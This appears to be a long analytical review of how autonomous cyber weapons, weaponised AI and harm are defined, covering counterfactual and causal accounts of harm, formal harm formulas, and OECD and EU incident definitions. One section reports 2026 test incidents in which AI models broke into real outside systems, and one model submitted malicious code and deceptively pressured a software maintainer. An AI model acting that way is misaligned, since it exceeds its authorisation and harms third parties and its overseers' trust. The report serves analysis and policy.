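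Despite the paper's title, the definition doesn't mention AI. Nayak and colleagues apply it to eleven past operations. One is Stuxnet, the 2010 program that targeted Iran's uranium centrifuges. Another is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years. Nayak and colleagues observe that no operator reviews a set of targets continuously for that long, but this is weak evidence that software chose the targets.

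Requiring state authorisation has odd results. WannaCry, a self-spreading extortion program that hit British hospitals in 2017, is on the list because governments attributed it to North Korea, although its motive was apparently money. The attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, also used extortion software and was "plausibly autonomous", but Nayak and colleagues exclude it because the attackers were criminals. The requirement suits their purpose of holding states responsible, but it is little use to a hospital under attack, which has to decide what the program is before anyone has traced it.

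The word "within" is also a problem in the proposed treaty clause, which would make a state responsible for harm that its system causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation". NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian tax software, did damage in 65 countries. Its operators could argue that they had authorised an attack on only one of them, so the clause would not cover the damage in the others.

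In other respects the definition is fairly narrow. Logistics software doesn't qualify, because it has no targets, and a propaganda bot probably doesn't, because posting messages isn't clearly one of the five actions. But the definition does cover defensive software. Nayak and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that protects a state's own networks, and they treat it as an autonomous cyber weapon even though its authorisation rules out disruption or destruction outside those networks.

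They then score how much human control each system allows. The score is a weighted sum of five ratings between 0 and 1: how well the state understands the system (weight 0.25), can predict it (0.25), can override it (0.30), has time to intervene (0.10) and can audit it afterwards (0.10). The pass mark is

0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R),

where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With π at 0.85 and R at 15, the pass mark is 0.875. The eleven operations score between 0.19 and 0.66, and the imaginary defence scores 0.91.

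Nayak and colleagues call these numbers illustrative, and they require a separate check on each rating in addition to the sum. Without that check, a system with a zero for time and perfect ratings on everything else would score 0.90 and pass, even though nobody could use the override before the damage was done.

### Weaponisation by intent or capability

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, define a broader category, weaponised AI. They count AI as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to create an "asymmetric advantage" in conflict, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do either. Substantial help towards either effect also counts. They want American export controls to be based on this definition instead of on the computing power used to train a model, because small specialised systems can be dangerous too.

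The first half of the definition concerns what people do, and distinguishes a terrorist group's misuse of a model from a researcher's study of poisons. Since intent is hard to prove, the second half covers any system that can already produce the effects. A model that can design new pathogens counts as weaponised, whatever its developers intended. "Weaponisation" normally refers to a deliberate act, but under this definition training alone can be enough.

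Logistics software can fall under the definition. Gupta and Reddie explain that an asymmetric advantage lets a smaller force neutralise a larger one. They say this covers uses such as logistics optimisation and intelligence analysis, but not routine commercial efficiencies. The same scheduling program might save a supermarket diesel and get an army's fuel to the front a day earlier, so it is hard to classify using only the capability half of the definition. Maven fits much more clearly because it helps people carry out physical attacks.

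Under Gupta and Reddie's definition, propaganda tools count if they can produce, at scale, targeted material designed to incite violence, disrupt critical civic processes or imitate official communications. Almost any good language model can write such material. Gupta and Reddie say the definition can exclude a large general-purpose model in benign use when there is no credible scenario for misusing it. Few capable language models, if any, seem to meet that condition unless their safeguards count as removing the capability, and the definition doesn't settle whether they do.

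Gupta and Reddie count a model as weaponised only if the harm is immediate or achievable with modifications that take few resources. A model that monitors crops doesn't qualify if it would need substantial retraining or redesign to find military targets. This restriction is useful, but it will exclude fewer models as retraining takes fewer resources. Their evidence includes a specialised dataset, of Chinese origin, for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. For someone who already has such a dataset, the retraining may not be very substantial.

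### The car at the gate

Lundgren and Wood classify a self-driving car that an insurgent sends into the gates of a military base as a thing used as a weapon. They cite a distinction from the philosophy of technology between an artefact's proper function, which its designer intended, and an accidental function, which a user gives it. The car's proper function is to carry passengers.

The schema can still cover the attack if the definition of an autonomous system is combined with a requirement that somebody uses the system to attack, whether or not anyone designed it for that, instead of a requirement that it be a weapon. A rule about attacks could adopt this version, while rules on developing and exporting weapons could keep the stricter one so that they wouldn't apply to car factories.

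The insurgent has disabled the crash-avoidance system, which complicates the example because it is a small act of design. Most people would readily call a car packed with explosives a weapon. It seems reasonable to say that this car has become a crude weapon, while the thousands of others from the same factory have not.

An attacker may not need to modify a general-purpose AI model, because its proper function is to do a wide range of tasks on request, which may include breaking into a computer. The same model can look for security flaws for a company that wants to fix them or a thief who wants to exploit them.

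### Models that entered real systems during tests

Several such models attacked outside systems in 2026, although nobody had intended them to. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

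In July, a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute went wrong when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, according to its report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model's behavior therefore can't be fully explained by a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation.

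The main definitions of autonomous weapons exclude all these cases. The Pentagon's directive leaves out cyberspace capabilities, paragraph 25 of the Geneva report requires a weapon, and Taddeo and Blanchard require physical force. Lundgren and Wood's version for things used as weapons is harder to apply, because the testers used the models to attack but intended the targets to be simulated.

The models acted against real targets without a person approving each step, which fits Nayak and colleagues' definition. But the definition excludes the companies' tests because no state had authorised them. The British test comes closer because a state body ran it. However, the institute had presumably authorised only a test, not an attack on a stranger's project, so the model probably acted outside its authorisation.

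Only Gupta and Reddie's definition clearly includes the models, through the part that concerns capability. Breaking into a real system is very strong evidence of "immediate capability". However, the definition would have included the same models the day before the tests, and it includes them even when they are repairing software. It therefore identifies systems that could break into others, but not the occasions when something went wrong.

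The institute says its test caused no harm. That may be right if harm means damage to the software, but less obviously so if harm includes deceiving and pressuring the maintainer.

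## What harm is, in philosophy and in causal models

Whether the British test harmed the maintainer depends on what harm is. Most philosophers start from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. As Hanna (2015) puts it in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for a person if they are better off in "the closest possible world" where it doesn't occur, roughly the one that otherwise differs least from ours.

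Applying this to the maintainer means comparing the week they had with the week they would have had without the malicious code and the pressure. If the episode took some of their time and peace of mind, it harmed them slightly, even if the software was fine.

The main rival is the causal account, on which harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state. One version lists pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death as bad states. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings surely harms them, although having half a jackpot isn't a bad state. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* concludes that probably neither account is true, because both face counterexamples that seem to refute them.

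An event can also harm someone in one respect and help them overall. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The counterexamples below concern overall harm unless otherwise noted.

### A bombed camp and a set of golf clubs

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone above two neighbouring camps. One camp holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to attack and kill all the refugees. The drone can't tell which is which, and it bombs the refugees.

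If the drone had not fired, the rebels would have killed the same people. The refugees are therefore no worse off, and on the counterfactual account the drone didn't harm them. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause acts first and prevents a second from doing the same damage. The refugees did lose the time until the rebels' attack, perhaps an hour, and a defender of the account might count that loss as harm, but it hardly seems to be the full extent of the harm.

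The account also implies harm where there seems to be none. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than if Batman had handed them over, so on this account Batman has harmed him. Most people would say Batman merely failed to benefit Robin.

Both problems have led philosophers to look for a better comparison. One option is to compare people with how they were before the event. On this view, Batman did not harm Robin, because Robin had no clubs before. But a nurse who withholds a cure may leave a patient as ill as before, and this comparison would then oddly imply that the nurse did no harm.

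The philosopher Daniel Immerman instead proposes asking how the person would have fared if the agent had done nothing to them. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) reports Immerman's claim that this avoids the pre-emption problem. It helps in some cases. If the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both, the counterfactual account implies that he did no harm, but Batman is clearly worse off than if the Joker had done nothing. It doesn't seem to help with the drone, because the rebels would have killed the refugees even if the drone had done nothing.

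In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme traces several of these objections to the mistake of judging every act by the same criterion. Thieme holds that a situation raises particular questions about what is good for someone, and that only some of the possible acts are relevant to those questions.

Alastair Norcross goes further and argues that an act is harmful only relative to an alternative that the context supplies. Ben Eggleston objects in *Some Acts Really Harm* that someone could then have spoken truly yesterday in calling an act harmful, even though the act was not harmful. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), Norcross grants that his view has some strange implications but replies that a radically different approach was bound to have some. The larger, practical difficulty for a regulator is that a company and the person it injured will probably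 compare the act with different alternatives.

### Bradley's case for dropping the concept

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Ben Bradley argued that philosophers should stop trying to repair the concept of harm. The counterfactual account faces counterexamples that seem fatal, and no alternative has won wide acceptance. In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that other, better-behaved notions should replace it.

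Bradley also set out what a good theory of harm should do. Unruh lists "amorality" among these requirements, which roughly means that the theory shouldn't build moral judgements into harm itself. This makes the golf clubs example harder to deal with, because the natural explanation, that Robin had no right to expect them, is at least partly a moral judgement.

Several philosophers have defended the concept of harm or the counterfactual account of it. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), by Justin Klocksiem, takes on five objections, including that the account makes it hard to see how one could harm people while benefiting them. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) replies to Bradley. It examines several claims, including that the concept is defective and that harm is morally insignificant, and finds that none makes a good case for scepticism.

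Dropping the word "harm" would probably not achieve much. A court that asked only about pain would still have to decide how much a drone strike caused and how much the rebels would have caused without it. Lawmakers also keep using the word. The European Commission's 2021 draft AI law used it more than 25 times, and people the Commission consulted asked for a definition.

### Structural causal models

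Both 2022 proposals to define harm formally use structural causal models. Such a model consists of variables and equations. Some variables stand for background facts, such as a patient's genes, and their values come from outside the model. Given those values, the equations determine the value of every other variable from the ones that directly influence it.

To find out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, one keeps the background facts fixed, replaces the equation for the action with the alternative action, and solves the remaining equations again. The actual outcome helps narrow down the background facts. For example, if a patient died after taking a drug, they can't have had genes that guarantee survival on the drug.

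Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, so half of them die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments result in 80% of patients surviving, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

Their model has three background facts about each patient, all independent of one another:

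- The patient is robust enough to survive the disease untreated (probability 0.5).
- The patient is resistant to treatment 1 (probability 0.4).
- The patient is allergic to treatment 2 (probability 0.2).

In the survival equation, untreated patients live if they are robust, patients on treatment 1 live if they are robust or not resistant, and patients on treatment 2 live if they are not allergic. Treatment 1 therefore never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Treatment 2 kills patients who are both robust and allergic, who make up 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of all patients.

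That 10% comes from the model, not the survival rates. A trial can show that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment 2. But no patient can both take the treatment and go without it, so the trial can't show how many of those who died with treatment 2 would have lived without it. The true figure could be anywhere from zero, if they would all have died anyway, to 20% of patients, if they would all have lived. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) likewise finds that observational data can't determine this kind of harm without further assumptions.

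### Expected harm

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a formula. They compare the action someone took with a default action, which the user of the formula chooses. If someone took action a in context x and the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

Here ā is the default action, Y_ā is the outcome it would have had, and U measures how good things are for the person affected. The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have led to, and it becomes an integral if outcomes vary continuously. Taking the maximum with zero means that only outcomes better than the actual one count. To get the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it, one averages over its possible outcomes:

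E[h | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) × h(a, x, y).

Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment. Treatment 2 kills a patient with probability 0.2, and a patient it kills would have had a 0.5 probability of surviving untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is zero.

The matching formula for benefit counts only outcomes worse than the actual one. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. That gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2), so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. To break the tie, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected utility, where λ is the agent's "harm aversion". Treatment 1 has no expected harm, so any λ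 above zero favours it.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalizes variable returns will never choose the trade, however large the penalty, because the trade leaves the existing risk in place. It will shrink or cancel the investment instead. A harm-averse assistant can choose the trade because it distinguishes losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway.

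But it does so only if λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies Alice's stake by 20, so a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss. The definition of harm doesn't determine λ, so someone would have to choose it with care.

### Agents that cannot reason counterfactually

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can't reliably avoid harm if its objective depends only on the context, its action and the outcome. They call such objectives factual. Examples include expected utility and a reward learned from human feedback. The theorem assumes that the agent has a default action and at least two others, and that outcomes matter enough for the best result of any action to beat the worst result of any other.

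Under those conditions, for any factual objective, the environment can change in a way that means maximising the objective can lead to needless harm, even if the agent is retrained in the new environment. Harm is needless if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

The proof constructs two environments and gives each action the same outcome probabilities in both. Action A is more harmful than action B in one environment and less harmful in the other. A factual objective depends only on those probabilities, so it must rank A and B the same way in both environments and can avoid the needless harm in at most one.

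The theorem shows that such a change exists, not that it is likely. It also creates a difficulty for agents that do reason counterfactually. Outcome data look the same in both environments, so an agent can't work out which one it is in from any amount of such data. It needs the right causal model, and must get part of that model from another source. Richens and colleagues describe ways to put an upper limit on the harm when the model is unknown.

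Their experiment concerns doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They took a model of how symptoms respond to dose from an earlier pooled analysis of randomised trials, and treated taking no drug as the default. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. Setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. A dose slightly below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average benefit by only 2%.

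This is a calculation, not a new trial, and harm here means only that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. Part of the result also depends on an assumption that trials can't check, which is that the random factors affecting a patient at the actual dose would have been the same at a dose of zero. Still, a 90% reduction for a 2% loss suggests that the choice of objective could matter a lot in practice.

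### Actual causation and default utility

Beckers and colleagues keep the comparison with an alternative in their definition of harm, but they use a more refined test of causation in place of asking whether the person would have been better off. They also replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being below which harm becomes possible.

Their test of causation comes from Halpern's earlier work on actual causation, which is when one particular event causes another. The simplest test is whether the outcome would have been different without the event. In Halpern's test, one may also hold some other variables fixed at their actual values when imagining the alternative. The event and the outcome must both have happened, and the cause can't include irrelevant parts.

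An action then harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the utility of the actual outcome is below the default utility.
- H2: the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

It *strictly* harms them if a third condition also holds:

- H3: the alternative, with nothing held fixed, would not have led to a worse outcome.

The extra step deals with the drone case by holding fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees, because the drone had already done so. If the bomb is then removed, the refugees live. The bombing therefore caused their deaths, and it harmed them as long as the default is that they stay alive.

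Whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs depends on the default utility. If Robin's default is having no clubs, keeping them from him does no harm. But if he has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs at the start of every season, the default might reasonably be that he gets them, and then Batman harms him by keeping them. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip may have been harmed in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects tips. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility a strength. They suggest that people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient by euthanasia may be assuming different defaults.

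Richens and colleagues object that holding facts fixed counts too many acts as harmful. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier only if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him only if the officer doesn't. The second one shoots him. He would have died whatever the officer did. But if we imagine a rescue attempt while holding fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, the soldier lives. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him. Requiring strict harm makes no difference, because the actual result of a rescue attempt would have been equally bad, not worse.

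This seems to be a serious problem. The extra step gives the right answer about the drone but the wrong one about the officer, and the definition has no rule about which facts one may hold fixed. It does require a carefully chosen model, and Beckers and colleagues stress that they don't expect there to be a single correct one.

In another counterexample, Alice steals money from Bob, and his colleague Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. If Bob's default is the money he started with, he ends up at the default, so H1 fails and, under the definition, Alice's theft did no harm. One could raise the default, but it is hard to see why Bob should expect more money than he had.

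### The car and the safety fence

Beckers and colleagues wrote their definition with autonomous systems in mind, and their main example is a self-driving car on a motorway. The car detects a stationary car ahead. Its design standard gives the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob much less severely than hitting the stationary car would have. Bob complains that the car harmed him, and adds that he could have swerved around the obstacle if he had been warned.

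Beckers and colleagues use five variables. C is 1 if there is a stationary car, F is 1 if the system steers for the fence and 0 if it does nothing, FH is 1 if the car hits the fence, and CH is 1 if it hits the stationary car. The last variable, O, is the outcome for Bob, with a utility equal to its value. The equations are:

- F = C, since the system steers for the fence only because of the obstacle.
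- FH = F, since steering for the fence means hitting it.
- CH = 1 if C = 1 and FH = 0, and otherwise CH = 0.
- O = 1 (no injury) if the car hits nothing, 0.5 if it hits the fence, and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

In the actual case, C, F and FH are 1, CH is 0 and O is 0.5. With a default utility of 1, the value of being uninjured, H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 holds because if CH is held at its actual value of 0 and F is changed to 0, the car hits neither the fence nor the obstacle, and O is 1. So steering into the fence, rather than doing nothing, caused Bob to be injured rather than uninjured, and the system harmed him.

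It did not strictly harm Bob. If we change F to 0 and hold nothing fixed, the car hits the obstacle and O is 0. That outcome is worse than what happened, so H3 fails. The manufacturer can argue that its policy harmed Bob but was justified.

Bob would give F a third value, 2, for alerting the driver. If he is right about his driving, that option leads to O = 1. All three conditions then hold, and the system strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer can agree on every fact about the crash and still disagree about whether an alert belongs among the system's options.

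Richens and colleagues don't discuss this car, but their formula can be applied to it. If the default is to do nothing, Bob would have ended up with 0 instead of 0.5, so the harm is zero and the benefit is 0.5. If the default is to alert him, the harm is 0.5. Their path-specific version of the formula leaves out chosen routes by which an action has its effects. Leaving out the fact that hitting the fence prevented the other collision makes the harm 0.5 even when the default is to do nothing.

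| Alternative to steering into the fence | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues, default "uninjured" |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No harm, benefit of 0.5 | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Do nothing, ignoring the collision this would cause | Harm of 0.5 | Not a separate case: H2 already allows it |
| Alert Bob, who then avoids the crash | Harm of 0.5 | Strict harm |

The two definitions give different results only in the first row, and even there both results rest on the same facts. One definition counts the action in that row as harm, although it left Bob better off than doing nothing would have. That may strike many people as wrong, but the label records that the car injured him, which an investigator would want to know.

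Beckers and colleagues complain that a modeller who can pick which paths to ignore can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that two situations can have identical causal structures and still call for different answers. In one of their examples, a thief steals $1 from Bob and thereby stops a better thief from stealing $2. In another, someone shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. Both cases have the same equations, but most people think the thief harmed Bob and are less sure about the shooter. Richens and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of harm, direct and total, and that we have to specify which we mean.

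### How much harm

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* covers only whether harm occurred. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure it. If the actual outcome is o and the alternative would have caused o′, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

where u is utility and d is the default. If there are several alternatives, the largest figure counts. For Bob and the fence this comes to 0.5.

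For the two treatments, the measure gives different results from the formula of Richens and colleagues. The default is now that the patient recovers. Treatment 2 causes all the deaths that follow it, so it harms 20% of patients. 20% of patients also die after treatment 1, and 80% of those would have survived with treatment 2. Although the worst treatment 1 can do is fail to work, it therefore harms 16% of patients.

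Richens and colleagues think this misdescribes medicine. Doctors usually call a drug less effective, not harmful, when another one would have worked better. On the measure in *Quantifying Harm*, treatment 1 would harm nobody until someone invented treatment 2, and would then harm 16% of patients.

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, treating nobody harms nobody, so leaving everyone to the disease would look better than treatment 2. That is right for someone who cares only about minimising harm. But Richens and colleagues subtract harm from utility, and under their rule treating nobody beats treatment 2 only if λ is above 3.

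Statisticians have argued over much the same question in medicine. Judea Pearl and Scott Mueller want doctors to give extra weight to patients who would die if treated but live if untreated. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), Sarvet and Stensrud warn that when the outcome is death, policies chosen this way will in general lead to more deaths. This happens in the treatment example, where a doctor with λ at 4 would withhold treatment 2 if it were the only one available, and half the patients would die instead of a fifth.

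A rule about harm can therefore lead to many deaths, and accepting those deaths requires a reason. "First, do no harm" might be such a reason, if it really means that killing one patient is several times worse than failing to save one.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) replied to Mueller and Pearl in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*. They show that an analysis based only on experimental results always leads to the same determinations of harm as a counterfactual analysis. Supporters and opponents of counterfactuals would therefore make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. This result is hard to reconcile with two treatments that have the same survival rates but different harms, unless the experiment also records something else, such as whether patients died of an allergic reaction or of the disease.

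*Quantifying Harm* also considers harms that are uncertain or spread over many people. Suppose driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. If a life is valued highly enough, minimising expected harm favours the slower speed, but most people would rather buy a driverless car that goes at the limit. Beckers and colleagues can match this preference by weighting probabilities so that a very small risk counts as zero. The weighting may describe how people feel, but a regulator who adopted it would treat the extra deaths as no harm. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers will have to weigh how people judge risks against how they should judge them.

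Adding up harms across people is also a problem, because the total doesn't show whether the harm falls on only a few of them. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty if the average harm to a group identified in advance exceeds the average for everyone by a set amount. Someone has to choose the groups, the amount and the penalty.

An expanded version of the paper, which records Halpern's death in February 2026, takes up the medical debate. It argues that Mueller and Pearl's approach is a special case of the formula from Richens and colleagues, and so has the same weaknesses. It also proves that computing harm is intractable in the worst case, with a running time that probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect this to matter little, because most models of harm should be small. Richens and colleagues doubt that, since even their dosing model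 has a continuous range of doses and outcomes. (A problem that takes too long is still different from an undecidable one, which no program can solve in general.)

### A causal model, a utility scale and a baseline

Applying any of these formulas to a teenager using a recommendation feed requires three things that the formula doesn't supply.

The first is a causal model, which would have to include what the teenager would have done with the time. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends Halpern's definition of actual causation to other structures, including the possible worlds that philosophers use. The equations therefore aren't strictly necessary, but we still need some way to determine what would have happened otherwise.

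The second is a utility scale. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's own scale, but allow exceptions. They suggest that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, one might use the parent's idea of what is good for the child. A teenager who enjoys every minute of the feed may be well off on their own scale but badly off on a parent's.

The third is a baseline, which can be either a default action or a default utility. The company might compare its feed with a rival's, while the parents might compare it with no feed. The same feed could easily be harmless by the first comparison and harmful by the second. Richens and colleagues compare choosing a baseline to deciding whether a drug trial should test a new drug against a placebo or an existing drug.

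Some uses make these inputs easier to supply. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* studies software that helps experts classify cases. The baseline is the expert working alone, and the outcome is either right or wrong. The software does harm only when it leads an expert into a mistake they would not have made alone. Under certain assumptions, data can be used to limit how often this happens. Even in this simple case, much depends on the baseline. By the same standard, targeting software that relied on an outdated map would do no harm if the officer would have trusted that map anyway.

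An AI system meant to avoid harm also needs all three inputs, and it may have its own version of them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI's internal model of the world, on both the causal and the counterfactual accounts. A system could avoid everything that is harmful according to its model and still injure people in ways the model leaves out.

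## Harm in incident definitions, risk taxonomies and statutes

Institutions that record AI incidents or write AI laws list kinds of damage, such as injuries, lost property or violated rights, and require some link between the damage and an AI system. Most of their definitions therefore classify events, or risks of events, instead of machines. These institutions have mostly taken no position in the philosophical dispute over harm.

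### Accidents, misuse and structural risk

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early definition of AI accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. One example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The definition suited a research agenda for engineers, but it excludes deliberate harm done with a well-designed system.

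Many writers now sort AI risks by intent into accidents and misuse, as Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these two categories leave out structural risks, which arise when AI changes the circumstances in which people act. For example, if better sensors made a country's nuclear submarines easier to find, its leaders might feel pressure to fire early in a crisis, even though no system had failed or been misused.

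Intent alone is a rough way to sort accidents. The testers did not intend the break-ins during the 2026 cybersecurity tests, but the models were good at breaking in. Chin adds a separate dimension, competency, to distinguish a system that succeeds at something people don't want from one that fails at something they do want. The distinction matters for prevention because a more capable model would probably crash fewer cars but might break into more networks.

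The MIT AI Risk Repository and the 2026 International AI Safety Report classify risks without setting a minimum level of harm. The repository, a database that Slattery and colleagues first published in 2024, collects risks from existing taxonomies. It classifies them by cause (whether a human or an AI is responsible, on purpose or not, before or after release) and by seven subject areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. The Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs.

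Chin reviewed many such overviews and found their categories fairly subjective. This is tolerable when the categories only sort risks, since a risk can be listed under two of them, but it is a bigger problem in an incident register or a law, where someone has to decide whether an event counts at all.

### Hazards and incidents at the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies, wanted its members to use the same terms for AI failures. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote its definitions after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

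- injury or other harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption to the "management and operation of critical infrastructure"
- human rights violations, or breaches of laws that protect "fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights"
- "harm to property, communities or the environment"

An AI hazard is the same kind of event, except that it "could plausibly lead to" an incident, so near misses are hazards. A serious AI incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster, the most severe category, is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope" with its own resources.

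The basic definition sets no minimum level of harm, and its notes make it broader. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, disinformation can breach fundamental rights, and damage to a company's reputation counts as harm to property. Training a model on proprietary material might be an incident before anyone has used the model, if the training infringes copyright. Perset and Aranda let each country decide which incidents and hazards to address, so yearly totals from two countries may not be comparable even if both adopt the definitions.

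The word "indirectly" covers decision support, which most definitions of autonomous weapons exclude. If Maven did recommend the school in Minab as a target, and this helped bring about the strike, the strike was a serious AI incident even if an officer made the final decision. The phrase "series of events" allows small harms to add up, so a recommendation feed could cause a serious incident over several years, though someone would still have to show that the feed led to the harm.

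The OECD defines a hazard as an event or circumstance, while safety engineering usually defines it as a potential source of harm. Chin uses the engineering sense, in which a model able to help make a biological weapon is the hazard, the release of a pathogen is the event, and the deaths are the consequence. Perset and Aranda make the difference less clear by also counting elements of a system's design, training and operating context as hazards. Because "plausibly" sets no minimum probability, nearly every widely used AI system could be part of some hazard.

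The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, designed its AI Harm Framework for people who classify incidents, often from news reports. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), Hoffmann and Frase require an AI system, an entity that suffered or might have suffered harm, the harm itself, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. They separate harm that happened from harm that could happen, and tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a loss of privacy. Requiring a direct link makes their definition stricter than the OECD's. Someone applying it might well leave out the Minab strike, because a person's decision and an old map came between the software and the missile.

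### Serious incidents and systemic risks in the EU

The OECD aligned its definition of a serious incident with a draft of the European Union's AI Act, and the two definitions remain very similar. The Act's definition, reproduced in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), covers "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads" to a death or serious harm to someone's health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights", or "serious harm to property or the environment".

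The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition. It postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, so it may apply to few systems before those dates. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate duty for companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and report serious incidents. The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

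The law firm DLA Piper (2025) complained that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined. The Commission's guidance is meant to clarify them, although Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the July amendment. Under the guidance, any condition that puts someone in hospital can qualify as serious harm to health, which is a fairly low bar. Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price, so a wrecked delivery robot might qualify as easily as a wrecked power station.

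The reporting threshold is higher for fundamental rights. The Act's item on these rights omits the word "serious", but the European Commission interprets the item as if it were there and would require reports only of large-scale, significant interference. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

Under the guidance, an incident or malfunction causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. This is the philosophers' counterfactual test, with the useful addition of "in its concrete form". The refugees whom the drone bombed would have died anyway, but not from that bomb at that moment, so the bombing caused their deaths in their concrete form. The drawback is that almost anything that changes the details of a harm counts as a cause of it. If scheduling software mistakenly moves a dying patient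 to another ward, and the patient dies there ten minutes later than they would have in the old one, the mistake counts as a cause of the death.

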